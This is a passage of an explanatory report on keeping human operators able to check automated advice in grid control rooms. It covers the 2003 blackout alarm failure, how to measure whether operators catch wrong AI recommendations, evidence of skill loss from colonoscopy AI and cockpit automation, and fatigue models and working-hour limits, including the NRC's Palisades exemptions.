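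That test was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, on CORDIS, the European Union's research results service, covers the project's work up to September 2025. By then the team had defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating its tools, including software that simulates cyberattacks and failures. It had also drawn up protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. The account gives no results from operators who received wrong advice.

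*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, September 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators said that a more volatile power system needs more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant.

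Fifteen people are too few to show how common these views are. If 12 of them shared a concern, the true share among all Nordic operators could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%, even if the researchers had picked the 15 at random. The survey helps identify what worries operators, but their attitudes can't be used to estimate how many wrong recommendations they would catch.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

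On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in the northern Ohio service area of FirstEnergy, a utility whose alarm software had stopped working without any sign of failure. Operators relied on this software to alert them to changes, as they would rely on a newer tool to flag overloads, although it was conventional software that made no recommendations.

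The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon in its 2004 final report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that had briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
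| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the servers, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more 345-kilovolt lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects and the failure starts to spread |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

The alarms had been down for 88 minutes before the operators noticed. During that time they did not know that they had lost three important lines or that the remaining lines were carrying the extra power. The computer staff knew about the server failures but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working after the restart.

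All three lines were within their ratings when they failed. The first was at only 44% of its rating, so an operator looking for overloads would have had no reason to suspect it. The obvious clue would have been an alarm that it had disconnected.

The operators still had measurements on their screens, and people outside the company phoned them about odd readings. But they kept treating the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was sound, which is an omission error, and their understanding of the grid became less accurate with each line they lost. When they learned that the alarms had failed, they had 24 minutes left to work out the state of the grid and act. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout.

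The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, should also have noticed the problem, but its state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix a data error and forgotten to switch them back on. Two layers of protection were missing at the same time for unrelated reasons.

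NERC's 2017 guideline says operators should be able to monitor the status of their alarm and contingency analysis tools as well as the grid itself. One simple way is to send a test alarm every minute and show a warning on a separate system when it fails to arrive. That would have revealed FirstEnergy's alarm failure by about 14:15, though it would not detect a recommending tool that keeps running but produces bad plans.

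### Estimating how many errors operators catch

Counting how many bad plans operators catch at work is a direct way to test whether they notice them, but it takes longer when the software is better because fewer bad plans come up.

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 100 in a shift. The operator will meet one wrong recommendation every ten shifts on average. The number of errors needed to estimate the catch rate is:

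n = 1.96² × p(1 - p) / m²

Here p is the true catch rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the usual figure for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so the cautious choice is 50%, which gives the largest n. For a margin of ten percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. At one error every ten shifts, collecting them would take about 960 shifts.

An operator who works 200 shifts a year would need almost five years to reach the total. Eight operators could reach it together in about seven months, but their average would be a poor measure of any one of them. If the software improved to one error in 10,000 recommendations, the count would take 9,600 shifts. The employer would probably update the software long before then, making the earlier results out of date.

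Even after 960 shifts, the employer might not know how many errors there had been. Rejected plans are recorded, but a bad plan that the operator accepted may go unnoticed because it did no visible harm, either because the forecast was wrong or because the second line never failed. Suppose operators catch 60 of 96 errors and only 12 of the 36 they miss are ever discovered. The employer would calculate a catch rate of 83% (60 of 72), when the true rate is 63%.

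A simulator avoids both problems, because the trainer decides which recommendations are wrong and no real line depends on the operator's answer. If four of the 100 recommendations in each session are wrong, 24 sessions supply the 96 errors, and eight operators could complete those by doing three each. The sessions also give the false alarm rate, which is how often operators reject sound recommendations.

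As with planted signals, the result would probably be too favourable, because errors would be 40 times as common as in service. Repeated answers from the same eight people also give less information than answers from 96 different people would, so the real margin is wider than ten points.

An AI system's first wrong recommendation after months of good ones is the hardest case to measure, because each operator can be tested on it only once. A test of eight operators would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way. To get a useful estimate, several companies would have to run the same scenario and pool their results.

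Besides bad plans, the scenarios have to cover problems the software fails to flag and operators losing track of the grid. A trainer can leave an overload unflagged and record how long the operator takes to find it. To test situation awareness, the trainer can switch the software off mid-event, question the operator about the grid, and then time the recovery.

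## Skill loss and how it is measured

Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do unaided, caused by lack of practice. Operators who recover slowly after a trainer switches the software off may have become worse at working out a remedy without help, because they rarely have to. They may also just have lost track of the grid's state that evening, which a few minutes with the right screens can fix.

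### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating a process plant could leave its operators less able to rescue it. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong.
2. To take over, the operator has to control the process by hand and diagnose the fault.
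3. Both abilities depend on use. Hand control loses its timing, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need.
4. Automation removes the routine work that used to give operators this practice.
5. Operators usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

Bainbridge notes that when experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to keep correcting. After years of monitoring, a former expert may handle the plant like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

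Following a computer's advice also gives operators poor practice. Bainbridge expected operators who did so to react more slowly than those who worked out the actions themselves. GridOptions users still get some practice at choosing and carrying out a plan, but much less at diagnosing an overload and devising a remedy.

Operators of the first automated plants had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Experienced operators can lose these skills, and newcomers who have always had the software may never develop them.

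Employers need to know whether a team's average score fell because operators lost skill or because less skilled people joined. Suppose ten veterans each solve 80% of test problems unaided. If five retire and their replacements each solve 60%, the average falls to 70%, although nobody has lost any skill. Refresher courses for the veterans would not help, because the newcomers need to learn the job from the beginning.

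Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that veterans who have lost a skill can usually regain it faster than they first learned it, but they add that the delay itself is dangerous in urgent work. FirstEnergy's operators had 24 minutes to act in 2003, so a skill that took a week of practice to regain would not have helped them.

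### Which skills fade first

Bainbridge's argument predicts a decline but not its speed. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research on skills that people had stopped using. Its main result, as summarised by Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, was that people lost cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. This is a concern for control rooms, where most of the work is cognitive. But operators with decision support still use some of their skills every day, so they may lose them more slowly than people who stop altogether.

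*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern among 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand from raw instrument readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error, such as deviating from the correct speed, altitude or course.

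*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They were weaker at some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The closest equivalent for a grid operator is predicting where power will flow after a switch opens, when no tool has calculated it. An operator could be weak at this and still open the switch perfectly well.

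The experiment compared the pilots' skills with one another. It included no record of how well the same pilots had navigated years earlier, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

Recent practice seems to protect skills better than long experience. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Pilots who fly more often may also differ in other ways, so the study does not prove that practice caused the better performance. Still, employers should not assume that senior operators will keep a skill just because they spent decades building it.

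That makes it useful to record how often people practise. In the same year, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. A grid company could avoid this gap by logging each time an operator devises a remedy without the tool.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence on AI and skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

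*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. In a trial at these centres, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from about the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to adjust.

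The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. These were the results:

| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. It fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which suggests that they were mostly missing less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a change.

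The last column shows how a company could overestimate the benefit of a control room tool. If it compared performance with the software on and off only after installation, it would see detection rise from 22.4% to 25.3% and credit the software with a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even though the aided rate was no better than the unaided rate before installation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors performing the unaided procedures had also been using it.

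### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software throughout, so other changes that winter could have lowered detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

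In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier schedule could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could have helped to test this.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After adjusting for age group and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period, compared with 30% lower before adjustment, so age and sex explain little of the fall. The researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences, however, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

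Regression to the mean may have exaggerated the fall at some centres, because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to do less well in the next three. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points.

Even if the software did lower detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), called such a change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the software's marks may search each image less closely and concentrate on seeing the whole bowel. The letter describes this as unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the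 skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. That would fit a habit of waiting for the software's marks to appear. A doctor who kept this habit when working without the software would miss more adenomas, but could perhaps break it much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

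In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also treats the result as an early signal. The result is a good reason to test how control-room operators perform without AI, but the six-point fall is not a sound basis for estimating how much skill grid operators would lose.

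### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

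| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between those phases ran from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean their rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

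The timing of the tests could explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. Grid operators would be more like the Polish doctors, since their tool would stay in service and could fail on any shift.

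*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre where half the rooms had detection software. The 53 doctors (the number is from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) showed no decline in unaided detection. Those who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. However, doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

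Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software and 0.7% with it. They suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers were few, and too large for the software to make much difference to finding them. The team thought unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

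A test of grid operators should give more weight to more serious problems. Otherwise, operators could score higher by clearing more minor overloads than before, even if they had become worse at spotting one that could start a blackout.

### People who learn with the software

All the Polish doctors had learned their job without AI, so their results cannot show what happens to people who use it from the start. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such people may never develop the basic skills needed to step in when the software fails. Their paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment.

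The findings so far are mixed. Gan and Gan describe a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who found that AI assistance can affect how well people learn a programming library, and that the effect depends on how they use the AI. Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), cited in the *Reply to Henry and East*, reported that using detection software in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

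The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, their combined detection rate was still higher than at the start (36.3% compared with 31.9%), but mainly because the doctors with the highest initial rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The software therefore left no measurable gain or loss in skill. However, all of the doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they already had some unaided practice. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to measure their individual rates well.

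Bainbridge's argument suggests that control-room trainees would learn more if they sketched a remedy before opening GridOptions, but a company would have to test this. Trainees who sketch first practise devising a remedy, which they can then compare with the tool's strategies. They skip that practice if they open the tool first.

### Testing what operators can do unaided

There appear to be no long-run data on how grid operators' unaided performance changes after they start using decision support. Gan and Gan's examples of weaker unaided performance come from medicine and aviation. GridOptions is still new, and the published test of its users measured what they did while using it. A company that installs such a tool will therefore have to collect its own data.

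The first tests have to take place before the software goes into service. Without a baseline, a company in the position of the Polish centres would see only that operators do better with the software on. Later tests, perhaps every six months, should use simulator scenarios of similar difficulty with the software switched off. Operators would remember scenarios they had already solved, so half could start with one set of scenarios and half with another, then swap.

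Testing too often, such as every month, might prevent the skill loss that the company wants to measure, because every unaided scenario is also practice. That would be good for the operators tested, but their scores would be a poor guide to the skills of colleagues who had not taken the tests.

The pilots in Casner's simulator kept their hand control but had trouble tracking their position, and one overall score could have hidden the difference. Trainers should therefore score each part of the job separately:

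| Part of the job | What the trainer records |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the operator finds the cause of the overload, and how long it takes |
| Remedy | Whether the operator devises a plan that would work |
| Prediction | How close the operator's expected line loadings are to the simulator's results |
| Procedure | Whether the operator makes the right calls and operates the right switches in order |

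An operator who correctly follows the procedure for the wrong fault would score well on carrying out procedures but badly on identifying faults. Some scenarios should include faults that the trainer knows about but the operator has never met, since Bainbridge points out that written procedures cannot cover everything. Simple pictures are enough for practising some faults that are visible on a steady display, but operators need a simulation that changes over time to practise recognising a fault from how the readings change.

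The company also needs a comparison group that does not yet have the tool. It could install the tool at half its desks and wait a year before installing it at the rest. The effect of the tool is then the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

effect = (T2 - T1) - (C2 - C1)

T1 and T2 are the tool group's scores when tested without the tool, before it is installed and a year later. C1 and C2 are the comparison group's scores at the same times. Suppose the tool group falls from 80% to 68% of scenarios solved, while the comparison group falls from 78% to 74%. The tool's effect is (68 - 80) - (74 - 78), or -8 percentage points. The other four points of the tool group's fall would have happened anyway, perhaps because the later scenarios were harder.

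Measuring an effect of that size takes a lot of testing. If n is the number of scenarios that each group completes in each round, and m is the margin of error, then:

n = 1.96² × (sum of p(1 - p) for the four scores) / m²

The four scores in the example give a sum of 0.742. For a margin of eight points, just enough to tell the effect from zero, the number of scenarios each group must complete per round is n = 1.96² × 0.742 / 0.08², or about 445. That is about 22 scenarios per operator in a group of 20, or 56 in a group of eight. Few companies could spare operators for that long. Finer measures, such as the time to a correct diagnosis, should need fewer scenarios than pass or fail, and several companies could pool their results.

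Simulator tests show what operators can do when they know they are being watched. They may not show how operators perform on an ordinary shift, whereas the colonoscopy studies measured performance in ordinary work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of performance with and without AI, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. On quiet shifts, a grid company could have one operator work without the AI while a second watches the tool's output in case the first misses something serious.

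Comparing simulator tests with shifts worked without the tool would help separate lost skill from changed habits. Operators who do well in the simulator but poorly on those shifts still have the skill but are not using it. If they do poorly in both, the company can give them a few days' practice and retest them to see how quickly the skill returns.

Operators who join after the tool is installed have no earlier scores of their own to compare against. The company can instead test them at fixed points, such as 6 and 12 months after they qualify, and compare their scores with those of earlier recruits at the same stage. It will have those earlier scores only if it starts testing recruits before it installs the tool.

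## Fatigue and limits on working hours

An operator who solves every simulator scenario at ten in the morning may do much worse at five the next morning, near the end of a night shift. Practice doesn't make up for lost sleep, so regulators in several industries also limit working hours. Most of these limits count hours at work, which are only one cause of fatigue.

### What causes fatigue

Long periods awake are the most familiar cause of fatigue. In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid gave 40 people the same hand-eye coordination test during a night without sleep and, on another occasion, after drinking alcohol. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as with a level of 0.10%, which is over the drink-driving limit everywhere in the United States.

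Sleep debt is the shortfall that builds up over several days of short sleep. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, they had about as many lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. An operator saying they feel fit to work is therefore weak evidence that they are.

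The body clock makes most people sleepiest between about 3 and 6 a.m., even when they have slept well. It also wakes them early when they try to sleep during the day, so night workers often get only five or six hours of sleep.

Attention also tends to decline the longer a watch lasts. A break can restore it for a while, but doesn't replace lost sleep.

Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled industrial studies in 2003 and found that accident risk rose over successive night shifts. Compared with the first night, the risk was about 6% higher on the second, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. It was also about a quarter higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour shifts. Many of the workers had physical jobs, so the exact percentages may not apply to control rooms.

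### From a roster to a risk score

A fatigue model estimates how alert a person working a given roster is likely to be at each hour. One of the best known is the three-process model, developed by Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Folkard. It adds a sleep reserve, S, which drains while a person is awake and refills during sleep, to a body-clock effect, C. The third process is the grogginess just after waking, which has worn off by the start of the shifts below. Leaving out that and a smaller daily rhythm, the model is:

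Awake for t hours: S = 2.4 + (S₀ - 2.4) × e^(-0.0353t)

Asleep for t hours: S = 14.3 - (14.3 - S₀) × e^(-0.381t)

At clock time h: C = 2.5 × cos(2π(h - 16.8) / 24)

Alertness = S + C

S₀ is the reserve when the person wakes up or falls asleep. It is about 14 after a full night's sleep. A total below 7 means the person is probably struggling with sleepiness.

Suppose an operator works four nights in a row, from 19:00 to 07:00. Before the first, the operator gets up at 07:00 after eight hours' sleep and doesn't nap. After each shift, the operator sleeps from 08:00 to 14:00. At 05:00 on the first night, the operator has been awake for 22 hours, so S is 2.4 + 11.6 × 0.46, or 7.7. C is -2.5, close to its lowest point, and alertness is 5.2. The same method gives the rest of the rotation:

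| | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by the end of the shift | 24 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Alertness at 19:00 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Alertness at 05:00 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Hours of the shift below 7 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sleep debt at the start, for someone who needs eight hours | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A planner could use the number of hours with alertness below 7 as a risk score to compare rosters. This rotation scores 16.1. The planner could also use the model to decide which changes are worth making. For example, sleeping from 15:00 to 17:00 before the first shift would raise the operator's modelled alertness at 05:00 from 5.2 to 6.7.

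The scores for the third and fourth nights are probably too favourable. In this model, six hours' sleep restores nearly all of the reserve, so the growing sleep debt in the last row has almost no effect on the scores. That conflicts with Van Dongen's experiment and with the rising accident risk that Folkard and Tucker found. Some later models add a slower process to account for sleep debt.

Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch proposed a simpler check in 2005. It compares the hours a person will have been awake by the end of a shift with the hours they slept in the two days before the shift. In this example, time awake exceeds sleep by 8 hours on the first night (24 - 16), 3 on the second (17 - 14) and 5 on the third and fourth (17 - 12). The first night is the worst by both methods, but by this one the third and fourth nights are also riskier than the second.

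Either result is only as accurate as its assumptions about sleep. An operator who has a new baby or lives on a noisy street may sleep for four hours instead of six, which the roster would not show.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down Peach Bottom, its two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. One reactor was running at the time. The NRC had learned that for at least five months, control room staff, including supervisors, had at times been asleep or inattentive on duty, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and also fined individual operators.

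The NRC's 1982 guidance on fatigue, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, told plants to employ enough people for a normal eight-hour day and 40-hour week without heavy routine overtime. If a plant needed a lot of temporary overtime, nobody was to work more than 16 hours straight.

An eight-hour night shift is well within that limit, so a cap on shift length would not have kept Peach Bottom's operators awake. Having colleagues in the room did not help either, because the supervisors were sleeping too. The company's own review blamed weak plant management, an outdated station culture and delays in training replacement operators. Fatigue made people want to sleep on a quiet night shift, but it doesn't explain why the whole crew tolerated sleeping on duty for months.

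### The rules compared

The NRC made limits on working hours binding in 2008. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, the rule covers operators, maintenance workers and security guards because their mistakes can cause harm directly, and leaves out engineers because colleagues check their calculations. By the same reasoning, an operator who approves a software recommendation needs these limits too, because the decision may take effect before anyone checks it.

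These are the main limits for control room staff and the nearest equivalents:

| Workers | Maximum hours | Minimum rest |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | 16 in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days; a weekly average of 54, or a minimum number of days off | 10 hours between shifts (8 when a crew changes schedule); 34 hours in any nine days |
| US pipeline controllers | A maximum set by the company | Enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep |
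| US air traffic controllers | 10 hours of operational duty in a shift | 10 hours between shifts; 12 hours before and after a midnight shift |
| Most workers in the European Union | A weekly average of 48; an average of 8 in 24 for night workers | 11 hours a day, plus 24 hours a week |
| North American grid operators | None in NERC standards | None in NERC standards |

#### Reactors

The reactor limits come from *§ 26.205 Work hours* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as of July 2026. The limits apply together. After a 16-hour shift, for example, the limit of 26 hours in any 48-hour period leaves only 10 hours for the next shift. Six 12-hour shifts reach the weekly limit of 72 hours, but an operator can't work that many every week, because operators on 12-hour shifts must average 2.5 days off a week. That leaves an average of 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours.

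Since 2011, plants have been able to meet the 54-hour average directly instead of counting days off. According to the Federal Register (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, had asked for an average over a calendar quarter. The NRC allowed at most six weeks, and NEI's guidance lets a plant choose any averaging period from one to six weeks. A longer period allows more heavy weeks in a row. Someone who splits their time equally between 72-hour and 36-hour weeks averages 54 hours, and could work three 72-hour weeks in a row under a six-week average, but six under a 13-week one.

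During the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs, plants don't have to meet the average. Operators working on the outage need only three days off in each 15-day period. On 12-hour shifts, they can work up to 144 hours in that period, or about 67 a week.

A plant can also waive the limits for an individual, but the eCFR text on waivers requires a written reason and a face-to-face assessment no more than four hours before the extra work begins. Besides setting numerical limits, the hours rule has a performance-based part that requires plants to schedule shifts so that their length, frequency and order don't cause impairment, and to review once a year whether staffing is adequate.

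The NRC kept the same limits when it introduced a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026. The eCFR's *§ 26.202 General provisions for facilities licensed under 10 CFR part 53* also requires these plants to teach staff about sleep disorders, the body clock and the symptoms of fatigue, and to set out what happens when someone declares themselves too tired to work.

#### Pipelines and air traffic

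US pipeline rules let each company set its own maximum working hours for controllers and exceed that maximum in an emergency. The requirement to leave controllers enough time for eight hours' sleep restricts companies more. A 12-hour shift, an hour's journey each way and eight hours of sleep leave two hours a day for everything else. A company that added three hours of overtime could not show that its controllers had enough time to sleep before the next day's shift.

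After the FAA published an expert panel's report on fatigue in April 2024, it announced that air traffic controllers must have at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. In July it agreed with the controllers' union to require 12 hours off after a midnight shift as well and to limit consecutive overtime assignments, starting with the 2025 schedules.

The change targeted a popular schedule that controllers call the "rattler", which fits five shifts into four days by starting each one earlier than the last. A controller might finish a morning shift at 14:00 and start a midnight shift at 22:00 the same day. That eight-hour break falls in the afternoon and evening, when sleep is difficult. With a 12-hour break, the midnight shift could not start before 02:00.

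#### The European Union and the grid

The European Union's 2003 Working Time Directive covers nearly all sectors. It sets a firm limit of 8 hours in any 24 for night work that involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain. Countries or collective agreements can still allow 12-hour nights in a grid control room, because the directive lets them depart from the limits on night work and daily rest in services that must run continuously, explicitly including electricity transmission. Workers must normally get equivalent rest at another time. The weekly limit, an average of 48 hours, still applies, although countries can let individual workers opt out of it.

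In North America, NERC's personnel standards cover grid operators' certification and training, but no NERC standard limits their working hours. US federal labour law requires overtime pay for many employees but sets no maximum hours for adults. Companies and unions can agree their own limits. Gas pipeline controllers have more legal protection against fatigue than grid operators do.

### Palisades and the 60-day limit

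Palisades, a nuclear plant in Michigan, shows what can happen to a fixed limit when a company needs more time. The plant closed in 2022, and its owner later decided to restart it. When it regained its authority to operate on 25 August 2025, the limits on hours applied at once, and so did the 60-day outage allowance. The restart took much longer than 60 days. The NRC extended the allowance four times:

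| Period | Workers covered | Main reason the NRC gave for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 to 1 January 2026 | All groups, including operations and security | Two weeks beforehand at no more than 50 hours for the groups that had worked longest |
| 6 January to 6 March 2026 | Health physics (radiation protection), chemistry and maintenance | Two weeks beforehand at an average of no more than 48 hours, and earlier return to normal hours for some projects |
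| From between 13 March and 4 April to 2 June 2026, later extended to 18 June | Health physics, chemistry and maintenance | At least four weeks beforehand at no more than 50 hours for workers already on site, and four consecutive days off for the groups most at risk |
| 18 June 2026 to nine days before fuel loading | Operations, health physics, chemistry, fire brigade and maintenance | Low risk to the public while the reactor held no fuel |

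In each of the first three cases, NRC staff found the company's first proposal inadequate. NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) describes how the company first proposed only the ordinary rest breaks and checks by supervisors, then added the two lighter weeks when NRC staff asked how it would deal with accumulated fatigue. Operations staff had kept to normal hours until that exemption began, so other groups worked the longest hours.

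By January, workers in five groups had been working close to the 72-hour maximum, according to the NRC's January 2026 notice of the second exemption. Yet the company reported that nobody had needed a waiver since August. Three workers had fatigue assessments for cause, none of which found fatigue to be a factor. The outage limits were so loose that workers could work long weeks for months without a waiver.

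In a March 2026 notice, the NRC calculated that project workers had been allowed to work up to 72 hours a week on 166 of the previous 195 days. The company argued that more flexibility would help it manage fatigue. NRC staff disagreed, saying that another period of looser limits could make workers less able to do their jobs safely. The company also offered a monitoring plan, with regular messages about fatigue, observations by supervisors and extra time off where feasible. The staff considered these sensible everyday measures but did not rely on them in approving the exemption. The staff accepted that the plant might lose contract workers, who often choose jobs for the overtime, and that a delayed restart could affect the region's electricity supply.

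The NRC's June 2026 notice says that the staff reconsidered the nuclear risk after the third exemption and changed their approach for the fourth. The reactor was empty and its used fuel had been cooling for at least four years. In draft risk data for a larger two-reactor plant, the chance of used fuel being left without cooling water was about six in ten million a year. The staff concluded that a tired worker's mistake was very unlikely to harm the public before fuel loading, but noted that restoration work could leave hidden defects that caused trouble later. They again rejected the claim that longer use of outage hours served the purpose of the rule.

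*Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026) reports that fuel loading began on 30 August, so the last exemption ended around 21 August. A 60-day allowance had lasted almost a year, with some gaps. The limit still had some effect, because each application forced the company to explain its workers' hours and, in the first three cases, to give them more rest than it had first offered. But the work still ran on outage hours for most of that time.

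### The NRC's 2026 proposals

*Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in the Federal Register on 26 June, would let plants use alternative limits on working hours in some emergencies without first asking the NRC for an exemption. A plant could use these limits for up to 60 days if staff had to stay on site because of severe weather, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure. It would need an exemption to continue after that.

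The proposal takes its alternative limits from exemptions the NRC offered during the COVID-19 pandemic to plants that used other controls on fatigue. The limits the NRC accepted in 2020 allowed up to 86 hours in seven days and up to 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts, with at least six days off in 30. If a storm keeps replacements away, having a crew work every day for two weeks may be safer than leaving a reactor short of operators. After a few weeks, though, the crew would probably have a large sleep debt, and those living on site might also sleep badly.

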